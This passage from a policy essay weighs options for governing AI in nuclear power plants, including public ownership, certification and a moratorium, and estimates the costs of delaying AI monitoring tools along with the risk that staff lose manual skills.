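The United States has tried a similar arrangement before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress transferred its regulatory work to the NRC in 1975. Guerra and Khlaaf recount that the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, made it a priority to restore the credibility of nuclear power and commissioned two safety reports. This produced valuable safety work, including modern methods of estimating accident risk introduced in one of the reports, but people had good reason to question the commission's judgement of a technology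 it was promoting.

The earlier event tree suggests that ownership matters little compared with design. In that example, sharing data between the controller and the protection system made the risk 100 times higher. If the plant kept the shared data and changed only the owner of the controller, the new owner would have to make serious disturbances 100 times rarer to offset that increase. No evidence suggests that public ownership could do that.

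Private ownership can still create problems. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that AI companies are investing directly in the nuclear companies they expect to power their data centres. A single company could then sell AI to a plant, buy its electricity and own part of the business, giving it several reasons to want the plant to start quickly and keep running.

The best reply to the ownership objection is that a public operator can move more slowly, because it does not have to match a competitor's costs or satisfy investors. It could keep an unproven controller in testing for ten years. Its staff may also have access to secret information about threats. The US Navy reports that it has run reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident, which gives this argument some support.

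But the Soviet navy was also state-run, and its submarines had several serious reactor accidents, including a loss of cooling on K-19 in 1961. Public control allows caution but does not guarantee it. A government can also act on secret intelligence by banning a dangerous supplier, without running the AI itself. The case for option 5 is therefore weak unless private operators have shown that they will not follow strict rules, or a threat is so sensitive that even a supplier ban would reveal too much.

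Certification by an independent public body is easier to defend than government operation. But for most safety uses, the certifier would face the same lack of evidence as under option 3.

### The cost of restriction

Restrictions can also make plants less safe if they delay useful tools. Suppose AI monitoring would let each US reactor avoid one five-day unplanned shutdown every five years. A three-year delay would then lead to about 56 extra shutdowns and 280 lost days of operation. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about $270 million worth of electricity in 280 days. Safety systems would also have to respond to shutdowns that earlier repairs could have prevented.

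CISA's guidance includes a fictional project in which AI predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead, with targets of cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The real benefit could be much smaller, but the example shows which savings a plant should measure before it claims that a restriction is expensive.

Options 1 and 6 would preserve most of this benefit because they don't restrict monitoring and document tools. Option 2 would also allow most of these tools, as long as nobody used them for live advice in the control room. Options 3 and 5 could affect every tool, including those that do little harm when they fail. Exempting low-risk uses would preserve much of the benefit, but a plant would have to review the exemption whenever it gave a tool a new purpose.

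A moratorium could cost the most at microreactors, which need small staffs to be affordable. Even there, it would not rule out automation or remote operation. Conventional controllers can adjust a reactor's power, as the first stage of the PUR-1 test showed, and the rules for new reactors already allow more flexible staffing. The cost of a moratorium depends on how much more a learned controller can save, and nobody has shown that publicly.

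AI could also help plants that struggle to replace experienced workers who retire. A search assistant can help a new engineer find a repair that an older colleague would have remembered, and most of the narrower limits would allow such a tool. But CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI fails.

A plant that uses AI to cover a temporary staff shortage can still train replacements, but one that cuts jobs because the AI seems reliable may no longer be able to switch it off. A regulator could require each plant to keep enough trained people to work safely without AI, though this would remove much of the labour saving that makes AI attractive to plant owners.
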